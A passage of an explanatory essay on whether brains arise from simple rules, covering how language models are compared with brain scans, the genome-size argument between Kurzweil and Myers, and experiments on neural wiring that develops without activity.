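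The economist Robin Hanson answered that some systems are "a mass of details", which a builder has to master one by one. He and Yudkowsky had argued the day before about how much of this detail a baby starts with. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He said a baby has a good deal of genetically encoded information about which patterns to expect and attend to. Yudkowsky's view was closer to Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a mostly blank notebook. He thought an artificial system could start with substantially less than a baby does, because the programmers could supply some of what evolution had supplied and the system could work out more of it as it ran.

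Readers of the essay objected that people build things they don't understand all the time, and that machine learning routinely produces programs that nobody understands but that outperform handwritten ones. The history of flight also supports their objection, since the Montgolfier brothers' balloon flew even though they thought smoke was lifting it. It was enough that they had seen things rise over fires and could build, test and adjust.

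After language models became powerful, some readers defended the essay by distinguishing between enlarging a network that runs a fixed algorithm and enlarging a network that is then trained, since training searches for algorithms that nobody wrote. On this reading, Yudkowsky was right about fixed algorithms, and trained networks are closer to the evolution that he conceded would work. Gradient descent could also be called a substitute for insight that requires a great deal of data and computing power. I doubt many readers in 2008 would have taken the essay this way, since he didn't make the distinction and the networks of the time were also trained.

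By 2025 it was hard to argue that a lack of insight would keep trained networks from doing difficult things. That year, Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that people who had simultaneous five-minute typed conversations with a person and GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to adopt a particular persona, picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. By October 2026 newer systems had gone well past both results. Yudkowsky's other complaint, that the builders can't foresee what they will get, has held up much better.

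### Whether anybody understands the result

Ganguli writes that "we hardly understand" how artificial intelligence works, and that its strengths and weaknesses are largely mysterious. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, call claims like this "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". They argue that people know the networks' mechanism, having designed and built them, and also know what the networks are for and what function they are meant to approximate. They add that experts can't predict everything a pendulum or a database will do either, yet nobody calls those incomprehensible. Guest and colleagues suspect that calling the networks mysterious helps to sell the products.

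All of that is true of the units and the task, but it leaves out the algorithm the units use to perform the task. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Someone can know that a program plays chess and runs on ordinary chips without knowing whether it looks three moves ahead or recalls positions from memory, which would make a large difference to how an opponent should play. When engineers train a chess network, they don't tell it which method to use, so they have to examine it afterwards to find out.

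Guest and colleagues also ask why understanding one unit shouldn't count as understanding thousands. Suppose a unit switches on when its weighted inputs add up to more than some threshold. No single unit of this kind can switch on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. It must stay off when neither input is on, so the threshold can't be below zero. Each weight must exceed the threshold on its own, but then their sum does too, and the unit also switches on when both inputs are on. Three units can do it: one detects that at least one input is on, one detects that both are, and the third subtracts the second result from the first. This works because of how the units are arranged, and in a trained network nobody wrote that arrangement down.

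So the builders of a language model, like Conway once he had settled on his rule, know the parts completely but not the full design. They are still in a stronger position than any neuroscientist studying a brain, because they can read every weight, repeat any run exactly and change one number to see what happens. Even so, *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) records a common complaint that networks used as models of the brain "replace one black box with another".

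### Comparing language models with brains

A network that holds a conversation is at least a functional imitation of the brain. Whether it is anything more depends on what happens inside the network, which researchers have tried to measure with a "brain score".

Volunteers read or listen to a text in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of brain tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. The researchers give the same text to a language model and record its activations, the numbers its units pass on. The scanner takes pictures less often than people hear words, so *Improve Language Model and Brain Alignment via Associative Memory* (2025), for example, averages the activations over the time between pictures. The researchers then find the weighted sum of activations that best predicts each voxel's signal. The score is the correlation between the predicted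 and measured signals, normally on text not used to find the weights.

Scans are noisy, so even a perfect model would fall short of a perfect correlation. Researchers estimate the best score possible with the data, called the noise ceiling, sometimes by testing how well some volunteers' scans predict those of others. They then divide the model's raw score by the ceiling, so a raw correlation of 0.3 with a ceiling of 0.4 becomes a score of 75 percent. The ceiling can be very low. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) keeps any voxel in which an ideal model could explain more than 5 percent of the variation.

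The best-known result is from *The Neural Architecture of Language* (Schrimpf et al., 2021), which compared 43 models with several sets of brain recordings. The best models came close to 100 percent of the noise ceiling on one set, and models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) compared 14 models with scans of people understanding sentences. Extra training in following instructions improved both the models' performance and the match, and the middle layers matched the brain better than the final one. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* went beyond correlation by altering models so that they matched brain activity less well, and their command of language got worse.

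The "close to 100 percent" figure covers only the part of a blurred blood-flow signal that stays the same across repeated measurements, and the fitting procedure can draw on thousands of activations to reach it. The figure therefore doesn't show that the model does nearly everything the brain does. Researchers often choose the layer as well. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) scores every layer of each model and reports the highest score.

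Other researchers tested what produces the match. Kauf and colleagues (2024) altered the sentences before giving them to the model, and found that the match depends mainly on the meanings of the words, and much less on word order or grammar. Schrimpf and colleagues had noticed that some networks with random weights also scored surprisingly well. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi and colleagues (2024) found that, in the recordings they checked, such networks predicted nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage could predict. They also showed that a common way of dividing the data inflates the scores, because it puts neighbouring moments of one scan into both the fitting set and the test set.

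I think the evidence shows that trained models and human brains represent some of the same features of language, especially word meaning, although nobody designed the models to do this. But two systems can represent the same features and process them quite differently, as the networks with swapped weights did on a very small scale. A brain score is therefore not enough to classify a language model as a faithful reproduction rather than a functional imitation.

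### A workspace inside a language model

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, claimed that neural networks can resemble the brain in how they are organised. They started from the global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed to explain conscious access. The theory holds that most of the brain's processing is automatic and stays out of awareness, while a small part enters a shared workspace and becomes available for speech, planning and deliberate reasoning.

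Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. The lens estimates how a language model's later words respond to activity partway through the network, averaged over many contexts. It picks out the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". The researchers call these representations the J-space, which lies in a band of middle layers. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a summary on Deric Bownds's MindBlog, the J-space has all five properties that the researchers expected of a workspace.

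The contents of a workspace can be reported, but this property is weak evidence here because the lens selects representations by their effect on the model's words. The evidence has to come from a workspace's other properties, such as the use of its contents in deliberate reasoning. If those hold up, training has found an organisation that neuroscientists had proposed for the brain and that no engineer specified, which is about as much support as the simple-rules argument could get. A possible complication is that the model learned from text written by people. If people's brains have workspaces, their writing may carry traces of them, and the model could have picked up the pattern from those traces.

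Anthropic asked Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, for a commentary. They know the theory as well as anyone, but *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) is not an outside review of a finished paper. They based it on several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, and the report changed during those discussions, partly in response to their queries.

### What evolved and developing brains have

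Changeux, the workspace theory's third author, had already written about artificial consciousness with Michele Farisco and Kathinka Evers in *Is Artificial Consciousness Achievable?* (2024). They take the evolution of the human brain as their reference and ask which of the brain's features seem to matter for conscious experience. They point to its organisation on many levels, from molecules to long-range networks, the activity it generates without any input, and a long childhood in which experience helps determine which synapses survive. Current artificial systems have at most loose counterparts of these features.

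Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023), in *The Feasibility of Artificial Consciousness through the Lens of Neuroscience*, make a related case about language models. The models receive text, whereas an animal has a body and a continuous stream of sensation that its own movements affect. The models also lack key features of the thalamocortical system, the loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Researchers have linked this system to awareness in mammals. Finally, an animal has to act to stay alive, at the level of its cells as well as its behaviour, whereas nothing comparable depends on a language model's answers.

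A transformer is a stack of nearly identical blocks. Ganguli contrasts this with the vertebrate brain, where the cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum each have their own ways of learning and have kept their basic arrangement for 500 million years. Training adjusts a network's connections by one general rule, and a language model's weights normally stay fixed once people are using it, whereas the mechanisms that restructure a brain keep working throughout life.

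Without the missing structure, a network may also need far more training data. Turing assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child. Ganguli estimates that a large language model trains on around ten trillion words, about 100,000 times the hundred million or so that a person hears or reads. He thinks part of the remedy may lie in how brains develop and in their specialised regions, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador attributes much of animals' quick learning to wiring they are born with. The gap is somewhat smaller for some purposes. Hosseini and colleagues (2024) found that, after training on only a hundred million words, a small language model predicted brain responses to sentences about as well as it ever would. But a model with that little training is far less capable with language than a person.

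None of these researchers can show that consciousness requires a feature language models lack, because no theory of consciousness has enough support to settle the question. Aru, Larkum and Shine conclude that the claim that language models are conscious is hard to defend given current neuroscientific knowledge. Farisco, Evers and Changeux think current systems can't have human-like consciousness, but they don't rule out a partial or different kind, and they want anyone who claims artificial consciousness to specify which kind they mean. The Anthropic result is about access, meaning which information a system can report and reason with. If consciousness consists in having a workspace, the result is some evidence that a language model could be conscious, but it gives people who think consciousness depends on living cells or on the thalamus no reason to change their minds.

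## How much of the brain's design the genome can hold

If animals learn quickly because they are born with useful wiring, as Zador thinks, they must inherit the information needed to build it. Most of the measurable inherited information is in the genome. In August 2010, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers argued publicly about whether the genome's size therefore limits how complicated a brain can be. They often misunderstood each other, and judging which of their points are right requires a little mathematics.

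### A million lines of code

Kurzweil is best known for predicting that machines will overtake human intelligence. At a conference that month he talked about reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out its design from the finished thing. Priya Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, reported his calculation for *Wired*:

1. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, the rungs of the DNA ladder. Each rung is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. (A byte is eight bits.)
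2. Much of the genome is repetitive. Lossless compression, which shortens a file without discarding information, reduces it to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of this concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. That is about a million lines of computer code.

The raw size is about right, since three billion base pairs at two bits each make 750 million bytes, and the genome is slightly longer than that. The sixteen-fold compression is much harder to defend. Lossless compression programs save far less than that on a human genome, because most of its repeats are old copies that have since accumulated differences. Discarding DNA that appears to do nothing could reduce the total to 50 million bytes, but that would not be lossless. It is also hard to divide the genes into a half for the brain and a half for everything else, because an embryo reuses the same proteins in many different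 places, as Mitchell and Cheney (2024) point out in *The Genomic Code*. Still, Kurzweil's argument works about as well with 750 million bytes as with 25 million.

Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* says that the brain is based on more than a few simple ideas, but that its complexity is "not vast" because the genome doesn't contain much information.

Ganapati's headline gave readers the impression that Kurzweil meant to build a brain from DNA within ten years. Kurzweil corrected this in a reply, which Myers quotes at length in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He had predicted only that we would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades. He had brought up the genome to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He meant it as an estimate of complexity, "not a proposed strategy" for reverse-engineering.

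### Myers's objections

Before this correction, Myers had rejected the idea that the genome contains the brain's design in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He wrote that the genome contains "a collection of molecular tools wrapped up in bits of conditional logic", which make cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. The brain forms through these interactions, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of them.

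One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids (the units that make up proteins). He says Kurzweil's method would shrink it to about 12 bytes. That isn't quite fair, because three base pairs specify each amino acid, so the sequence takes 138 bytes before compression, and a saving that comes from repeats across the whole genome doesn't shorten every gene by the same factor. But his main complaint is that the sequence doesn't show what the protein does. RHEB activates one complex of proteins, inhibits another, and helps control how fast cells multiply, all of which biologists had to learn by experiment. Myers says that simulating a brain would require knowing the same sort of thing about all of its proteins.

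In his second post, Myers drew on information theory to argue that if later interactions keep adding information to a process, the amount it started with doesn't limit how complex the result can be. He also rejected an argument that Kurzweil had added about repetition. Kurzweil said that one small module in the cerebellum, made of four types of neuron, occurs about ten billion times, and that a more complicated module in the cortex occurs about a billion times. Myers agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements, but replied that each of its pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell there, is still "as unique as a snowflake", and that the genome does not specify the differences.

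### The shortest description of a brain

Kurzweil needed the mathematical idea of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe, 2022) illustrates it with a Julia set, an intricate shape with new detail at every magnification. To draw one, a computer repeatedly applies a short formula to the coordinates of each point on a plane and checks whether the results grow without limit. Listing all the points would take forever, but the program that draws them is a few lines long.

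Suppose a programmer with unlimited computing power wants a program that produces the wiring of one newborn's brain. It could contain the baby's genome, a description of the fertilised egg and of the chemistry by which cells read DNA, and a record of everything else that affected the result. When it ran, it would simulate development up to birth. There may be a shorter program that gives the same wiring, but the shortest one can't be longer than this, so

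*K*(brain) ≤ genome + reader + input + *c*

Every quantity is a length in bits, and *K*(brain) is the brain's Kolmogorov complexity. "Reader" is the description of the egg, the chemistry and the physics. "Input" covers chance events inside the embryo and influences from outside it, such as the mother's body. The constant *c* covers the instructions that combine these pieces, and it depends on the programming language but not on the brain.

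Kurzweil counted only the genome. His limit is therefore sound only if the reader and the input are small, or if he adds them.

Myers's point about interactions between cells is weaker than it looks, because interactions can make a pattern more elaborate without adding to its shortest description. Nobody foresaw how the R-pentomino would end up in the Game of Life, but the five starting squares, the rules and the number of ticks (1,103, which takes eleven bits to write) completely describe the final pattern. Cells also interact by rules, and the formula already includes whatever follows from the genome and the reader.

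Similarly, the behaviour of the protein RHEB follows from its sequence, the other molecules in the cell and the laws of physics. Biologists struggle to calculate it because they lack knowledge and computing power, but neither affects the length of the description. In 2010, Myers mentioned that nobody could yet predict how a protein folds from its sequence. Programs such as AlphaFold can now do this for most proteins, though biologists can't work out everything a protein does in a living cell from its shape alone. This advance didn't change the limit given by the formula.

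Myers also wrote that "the genome is not the program; it's the data", and that development is the program. The formula includes both, so the total is the same whichever one is called the program.

### What the cell supplies

His argument is stronger if we take him to mean that the cell itself carries information. A sender can compress an encyclopedia to a single bit if the recipient already owns a copy and is waiting for a signal to open it. Similarly, the genome might be short because the egg supplies so much of the information.

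Jose (2019), in *A framework for parsing heritable information*, argues that organisms inherit an arrangement of molecules as well as a DNA sequence. He compares this with a self-copying machine that the mathematician John von Neumann designed for a grid world, a more complicated relative of the Game of Life. In one version, the machine's instruction tape holds 145,315 bits. The machine that reads the tape has 6,329 parts, each in one of 32 states, so recording their states takes at most 31,645 bits, about a fifth as much. (This leaves out the choice of the machine's shape, which Jose considers incalculable.)

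Nobody can yet calculate how much information an egg contributes to the brain's design. Jose cites an early estimate of about 42 billion bits for a single *E. coli* bacterium, seven times the size of the human genome, but this counted every possible rearrangement of the chemical bonds. The same method would give a far higher figure for a human egg, which is vastly bigger. Most of those rearrangements would presumably make no difference to the brain, but Jose says the amount of information that does matter is "currently not easily quantified".

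The information a programmer would need beyond the genome may be fairly modest. Mitchell and Cheney note that the mother's genome directed the making of the proteins in her egg. A programmer who already has the genome therefore needs to describe only how much of each protein there is and where it is. Mitchell and Cheney also compare the genome to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, an artificial network that compresses an image into a few numbers, from which its second half, the decoder, makes a similar image. Unlike this network, an embryo has to build its own decoders as it develops, with each new type of cell using the DNA differently, so the programmer has to describe only the first decoder.

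But an embryo also relies on physical laws that the genome doesn't encode, such as those governing membrane tension, cell adhesion and protein folding. A programmer would have to write those laws down. The known ones are short, so they would add little to the program's Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time. But using them to simulate an embryo molecule by molecule would take more computing power than anyone has. A practical program would have to replace the exact physics with a long list of measured approximations, which is closer to the work Myers had in mind.

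### Chance and experience

The snowflake argument depends on whether the programmer wants a particular brain or just a typical one. If the differences between neurons come from chance, any typical set of chance events will do for a typical newborn brain. A pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output looks random, can supply them. It could give each of a billion neurons a different shape without a list of the shapes. To reproduce a particular brain, the programmer would have to record the outcome of every chance event that mattered. Myers mentions both goals. He is right that nobody could emulate Kurzweil's own brain with a uniform array of modules, but his argument doesn't show that a typical brain needs a long description.

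Chance plays a large part in development. Mitchell and Cheney observe that genetically identical animals raised in almost identical conditions still turn out differently. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (De Domenico, 2025) gives a similar account of how noise in development affects the brain's connections.

Experience is harder to deal with. Kurzweil had written that the genome limits the information in a brain before the brain interacts with its environment. The neurologist Steven Novella answered in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that no such brain exists, because brains interact with their surroundings throughout development. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation, depth perception needs two working eyes, and the parts of the brain that handle language need to be exposed to it. Novella thought Myers was too harsh and gave Kurzweil credit for seeing that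 some technologies improve at an accelerating rate. On the brain itself he sided with Myers, because he thought Kurzweil had either overestimated how tightly genes constrain it or underestimated what interaction adds. (How much of the early wiring needs any neural activity is a separate question, which experimenters have tested in animals.)

Novella was right that Kurzweil left something out, but didn't say how much. Von der Malsburg and colleagues offer rough figures. They think a virtual reality program of a few gigabytes could reproduce what a small child sees at home, since the surroundings are simple and full of regularities. They also quote an estimate that people take only one or two bits a second into permanent memory, which comes to a few gigabits over a long life. That total is within the range Hillis guessed.

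If these figures are roughly right, the genome and a typical childhood together supply perhaps five gigabytes of information. That is a hundred times Kurzweil's 50 million bytes, but still tiny compared with a full list of the brain's connections. The estimate also leaves out whatever reads the genome, which nobody has measured.

### The processor and the game

Myers compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and then claims that operating systems, Microsoft Word and computer games must need very little information. He added that a perfect emulator of the processor wouldn't come with the game *Halo: Reach*, which somebody would still have to get and install.

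The comparison works for whatever a brain acquires from outside. Even a complete description of a newborn wouldn't include French or the route to a particular school. Kurzweil didn't deny this. According to Ganapati, he said at the conference that even a perfect simulation of a brain would do nothing until someone trained it.

The processor analogy fails for abilities that an animal has from the start. *Halo*'s programmers added information that was never in the processor, but spiders are born ready to hunt, as Zador (2019) points out in *A critique of pure learning*. A colt walks within hours. For these abilities, the cell is a better match for the processor, and the genome for the game disc. Myers could have made a stronger criticism of Kurzweil by arguing that measuring only the genome ignores the cell that reads it.

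### Why the genome can't be a wiring list

A wiring list would record, for each neuron, every neuron it sends signals to. Identifying one neuron among the brain's 86 billion takes slightly more than 36 bits, because 36 bits can distinguish about 69 billion neurons and each additional bit doubles that number. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the lower of the usual estimates, the list would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 450 terabytes.

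| What the description contains | Approximate size | Compared with the same species' genome |
|---|---|---|
| The target of every synapse in a human brain | 450 terabytes | 600,000 times larger |
| A yes or no for every pair of human neurons | 900 million terabytes | Over a trillion times larger |
| The target of every synapse in the worm *C. elegans* | 8 kilobytes | About 3,000 times smaller |

Other people get different totals because they make different assumptions. Zador rounds the number of neurons up to 10¹¹ and gets 37 bits per synapse. De Domenico uses standard 64-bit numbers and gets 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes). Crosscombe and Sato (2023), in *On the Existence of Information Bottlenecks in Living and Non-Living Systems*, assume 7,000 synapses per neuron and get 4.6 petabytes, though I get about 2.7 at 36 bits per synapse. A more efficient code would need fewer bits than any of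 these. For instance, the order in which a neuron's targets are listed doesn't matter, and a code that leaves it out saves about a quarter. None of this changes the result, because the human genome is too small by a factor of hundreds of thousands even if every base pair does nothing except specify synapses.

The worm C. elegans has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome has ample room for a list of every connection. Zador thinks that, at one extreme, a genome could encode such a list and development could turn it into a nervous system. He argues that a mammal's genome can hold only rules for wiring a brain, so evolution has had to compress useful wiring patterns into those rules. He calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. A single rule can cover any number of neurons, such as a rule that connects every neuron on a grid to its four nearest neighbours.

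Von der Malsburg and colleagues conclude that regular structure must dominate the brain. I think this goes too far. If the genome doesn't determine where each synapse goes, either a rule does, or chance and experience do. The arithmetic is consistent with both a highly regular brain and one whose genes set broad limits within which the details are random. Only anatomical evidence can show which is right. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, Novella says that neurons in the primary visual cortex form a grid that corresponds to the field of view, which fits Kurzweil's picture of repeated modules. But regions involved in abstract thought have no such simple map, and copies of a module can connect to the rest of the brain in different and meaningful ways.

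Researchers can also look for regularity by compressing a table of connections and seeing how much shorter it gets. *From Caenorhabditis elegans to the Human Connectome* (2014) treats the compressed size as an upper limit on the genetic information needed to specify the connections. It reports that the human network takes relatively little information to describe, because its connections are dense locally and sparse between distant areas. This gives Kurzweil some support, but only at the scale of brain regions, because nobody had a table of a human brain's individual synapses to compress.

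Researchers have since tried imposing a similar bottleneck on artificial networks, as in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. Peter Robin Hiesinger argues that a genome's rules produce their result only through growth.

### A short program is not an easy one to find

*Complexity of Intelligence* (2010), a blog post about the dispute, tries to defend Kurzweil by considering a program with a brain's abilities instead of a simulation of a brain. It concedes that a simulation would probably take more than 50 million bytes, because it would have to include the machinery that reads the DNA. But an engineer who only wants the abilities can ignore most of that machinery. The post argues that DNA and cells are naturally good at folding proteins and copying themselves, but that there is no reason to expect them to be especially good at producing intelligence. It concludes that a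 program with the same abilities should fit into about 50 million bytes.

This is a reasonable guess about functional imitation, not a proof. Some programs are short in one language and long in another, and evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to fit genes and the cells that read them to each other. The argument also doesn't apply to faithful reproduction, which the post abandons as a goal at the start.

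Even if a 25-million-byte program exists, somebody has to find it. People discussing the dispute online raised this objection at the time. They granted Kurzweil his million lines of code, but said that there are an enormous number of million-line programs and that he had given no reason to expect anyone to write the right one within twenty years. A file of 25 million bytes has 2 × 10⁸ bits, so it has 2^(2 × 10⁸) possible contents, a number about 60 million digits long. A computer that had tested a billion billion files every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶, a number with 37 digits. Many different files might work, but there's no reason to think they are common enough for anyone to find one by chance.

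Zador gives an example of how little a short description can help. One sentence can specify a very capable network by asking for whichever network plays the board game Go best. But nobody could have used that sentence to play Go without a search method and a great deal of computing.

Still, the size of the space rules out only blind search. A language model with a billion 16-bit weights is one of 2^(1.6 × 10¹⁰) possibilities, a far larger space than Kurzweil's. Gradient descent routinely finds good models in such spaces because each small improvement in the weights lowers the error a little. Hillis's sorting networks and Thompson's circuit also came from searches that rewarded partial success. To search for a brain's developmental program in the same way, an engineer would have to repeatedly change a rule, simulate the growth of a whole brain and score the result. Nobody can run even one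 such simulation. Evolution did the equivalent with living animals, and Zador estimates that it needed countless quadrillions of them.

Kurzweil expected to avoid this search by studying finished brains. The genome's small size is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to copy a brain. The genome is too small to specify the position of every synapse, so a healthy brain must work despite many accidents of wiring, and a copy with similar accidents might work too. But some early connections may have to be exactly right. Normal development produces these reliably, and engineers who don't know the developmental program can't identify them from the genome's size.

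## Animals whose brains develop without neural activity

Experiments on growing animals can show which connections a developmental program makes reliably. An animal whose neurons are silent as it grows cannot learn, so any circuit that works when the silence ends must have come from growth. Biologists have silenced neurons this way in fish and done something close to it in mice. The best evidence that neural activity also matters comes from other experiments, in which biologists closed animals' eyes or redirected their nerves.

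### How axons reach their targets

A growing axon has a mobile tip, the growth cone, with receptors for molecules in the surrounding tissue. Some of these molecules attract the tip and others repel it, and the axon lengthens behind it. *Role of Netrin-1 Signaling in Nerve Regeneration* lists four classic families of guidance molecules: netrins, slits, ephrins and semaphorins.

When Roger Sperry began his research around 1940, many biologists thought that nerve fibres grew without much selectivity and that use later sorted out the connections. Sperry tested this on newts and frogs because, unlike mammals, they can regrow a severed optic nerve. The nerve carries axons from the retina to the tectum, a part of the midbrain laid out as a map of the retina. He cut the nerve, turned the eye 180 degrees in its socket and waited for the axons to grow back. According to a memoir published by the National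 Academy of Sciences (2024), the question was whether vision would return to normal or the animal would always see the world upside down and reversed from left to right.

After their eyes were rotated, the frogs' aim was off by 180 degrees. When a fly was above and in front, they struck below and behind. *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* reports that neither experience nor training corrected the error. If use sorted out the connections, the frogs should have learned to aim correctly, since only correct aim would catch a fly. The error is what we would expect if each axon went back to its old place in the tectum, because every signal would then arrive as though the eye had never turned.

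In *Chemoaffinity in the Orderly Growth of Nerve Fiber Patterns and Connections* (1963), Sperry set out his conclusion that axons and their targets carry matching chemical labels. Biologists later identified Eph receptors in the retina and ephrins in the tectum as such labels, as *Revisiting chemoaffinity theory* explains. Both form gradients, with concentrations that change steadily across the tissue. Along one axis of the map, axons from the side of the retina nearest the temple carry the most receptor, and the back of the tectum has the most ephrin, which repels them, so they stop near the front. Axons from the nasal side are less sensitive and continue to the back. Other gradients order the second axis. A few genes can thus place a very large number of axons without a separate label for each one, which the genome is too small to specify.

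Sperry overestimated how fixed the wiring is. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* notes that frogs can eventually correct the connections between eye and tectum. In *Xenopus* tadpoles, the connections that combine the two eyes' views also realign after an eye is rotated. The labels determine where axons go first, but other factors can move them later.

### Mice that could not release neurotransmitter

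In 2000, Matthijs Verhage and colleagues reported that synapses in mice without the protein Munc18-1 release no neurotransmitter, either spontaneously or when a spike arrives. Neurons store neurotransmitter, the chemical that crosses a synapse, in small packets that must fuse with the cell's outer membrane to release it, and the packets can't fuse without Munc18-1.

The mice's brains still formed normally, with the usual layers, fibre pathways and synaptic structure. According to *Genetic disorders of neurotransmitter release machinery*, the mice died immediately after birth because they couldn't breathe. By then many of their neurons were also dying. *Trophic support delays but does not prevent cell-intrinsic degeneration of neurons*, a later paper from the group, reports that the regions that matured first were the first to degenerate.

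The group initially attributed the neurons' deaths to the lack of synaptic activity, which would mean that a brain can assemble without this activity but can't survive without it. Later evidence points to the missing protein instead. *Dysregulation of Synaptic and Developmental Transcriptomic/Proteomic Profiles upon Depletion of MUNC18-1* compared cultured neurons with and without Munc18-1 before any of them had working synapses. The levels of 399 proteins already differed, and few of these were known to depend on activity. The paper suggests that a neuron without Munc18-1 fails a developmental checkpoint and triggers its own death. If so, the deaths are poor evidence that neurons need signals from one another to survive.

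The mice are better evidence about how brains assemble, but only up to birth, and a mouse's cortex forms most of its synapses after that. Nobody could test whether the circuits would have worked, because the animals never showed any behavior. Their neurons could also still fire spikes, though the spikes had no effect across synapses. Anton Maximov's team at the Scripps Research Institute later found that neurons in brain regions that store memories can also form networks without synaptic activity, according to Neuroscience News' *Closer Look at Brain Circuits Reveals Important Role of Genetics*.

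### Zebrafish raised under anaesthetic

Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, tested behaviour as well as anatomy. They used zebrafish larvae, which at six days old turn and swim to follow a moving pattern. This response, which keeps a fish from drifting in a stream, depends on circuits that detect motion, distinguish left from right, add up evidence over several seconds and control the tail.

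The researchers first removed only visual experience. They raised some fish in complete darkness and projected moving stripes beneath them on day six, the first light the fish had seen. The median dark-reared fish made 94.9 percent of its turns in the correct direction, against 96.7 percent for fish raised normally. The dark-reared fish had a median of 94 percent on the first trial, so practice during the test doesn't explain their accuracy. Fish raised under a strobe light did almost as well as those raised normally.

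These fish still had spontaneous activity, which might have tuned their circuits. To remove it, the researchers raised other fish in tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks the sodium channels neurons need to fire spikes. The treatment began 36 hours after fertilisation, before spontaneous activity starts, and continued until day six. They tapped and shook the dishes to check that the anaesthesia was working, and if one fish reacted they discarded every fish in its dish. Electrode recordings from fish that had spent many hours in the drug showed no spontaneous spikes.

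They then moved the fish to clean water, kept them in the dark while they recovered, and tested them at different times. A fish that turned at random would be right about half the time.

| Time since leaving the anaesthetic | Correct turns (median) |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 hour | 55% |
| 2 hours | 75% |
| 6 hours | 89% |
| 24 hours | 93% |
| Never anaesthetised | 96% |

The improvement may be slow because the drug takes hours to clear from circuits that are already complete, or because the circuits use those hours of activity to finish wiring themselves. Barabási and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by imaging the brains of three fish as they woke for the first time, using a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. The neurons preferred one direction of motion as soon as they responded at all. If activity were tuning the circuits, they should have responded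 to motion in any direction at first and developed a preference later. The responses took about 90 minutes to appear on average, compared with 45 minutes in normally raised fish after a single hour in the drug.

That is good evidence that growth alone can produce tuned neurons, but it doesn't show how many. The researchers picked out small clusters of cells by hand because the cells in each responded alike, so they could easily have missed neurons that never acquired a clear preference.

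The fish did not develop entirely normally. They swam less than half as often as normal fish, even after a day of recovery. Many had hunched backs and uninflated swim bladders. Their brains had enlarged fluid spaces and a few dying cells, though the density of cells was normal. The deformed bodies probably account for some of the lost swimming, but Barabási and colleagues accept that the circuits that set the swimming rhythm may need activity to mature.

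Neurons under tricaine still release a little neurotransmitter at random, and their calcium levels still rise and fall. The researchers think this kind of communication is probably essential to building a brain. The mice lacked transmitter release but still had spikes, so neither experiment removed every signal between neurons.

Other zebrafish experiments had similar results. *Retina-derived signals control pace of neurogenesis in visual brain areas* describes larvae that never grew the cells connecting the eye to the brain. When researchers used light to activate neurons that normally respond to prey, four of seven of these larvae made the tail movement that starts a hunt, compared with five of seven normal fish. With so few animals, the experiment could have detected only a severe defect. Marachlian, Avitan and colleagues (2018), in *Principles of Functional Circuit Connectivity*, report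 that the basic pattern of connections in the tectum forms without input from the eyes, but visual experience changes its fine structure.

### Closed eyes and retinal waves

The best-known evidence that activity matters comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who in the 1960s sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut during its first months. When they reopened it, nearly all the neurons they recorded in the primary visual cortex responded only to the eye that had stayed open. Sewing an adult cat's eye shut did not have this effect.

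For years, many neuroscientists took this to mean that the cortex needs visual input to wire itself. Barabási and colleagues point to a less famous experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel closed both eyes and found the visual cortex "in a remarkably unperturbed state". That description understates the damage, since many neurons in those kittens responded abnormally or not at all. But the damage was less one-sided than the loss from closing a single eye, which suggests that much of that loss comes from competition, in which axons carrying signals from the open eye take over territory that the silent axons would otherwise have kept. Similarly, blocking one type of smell receptor in mice rearranges the connections considerably, while blocking all of them leaves the wiring largely unchanged.

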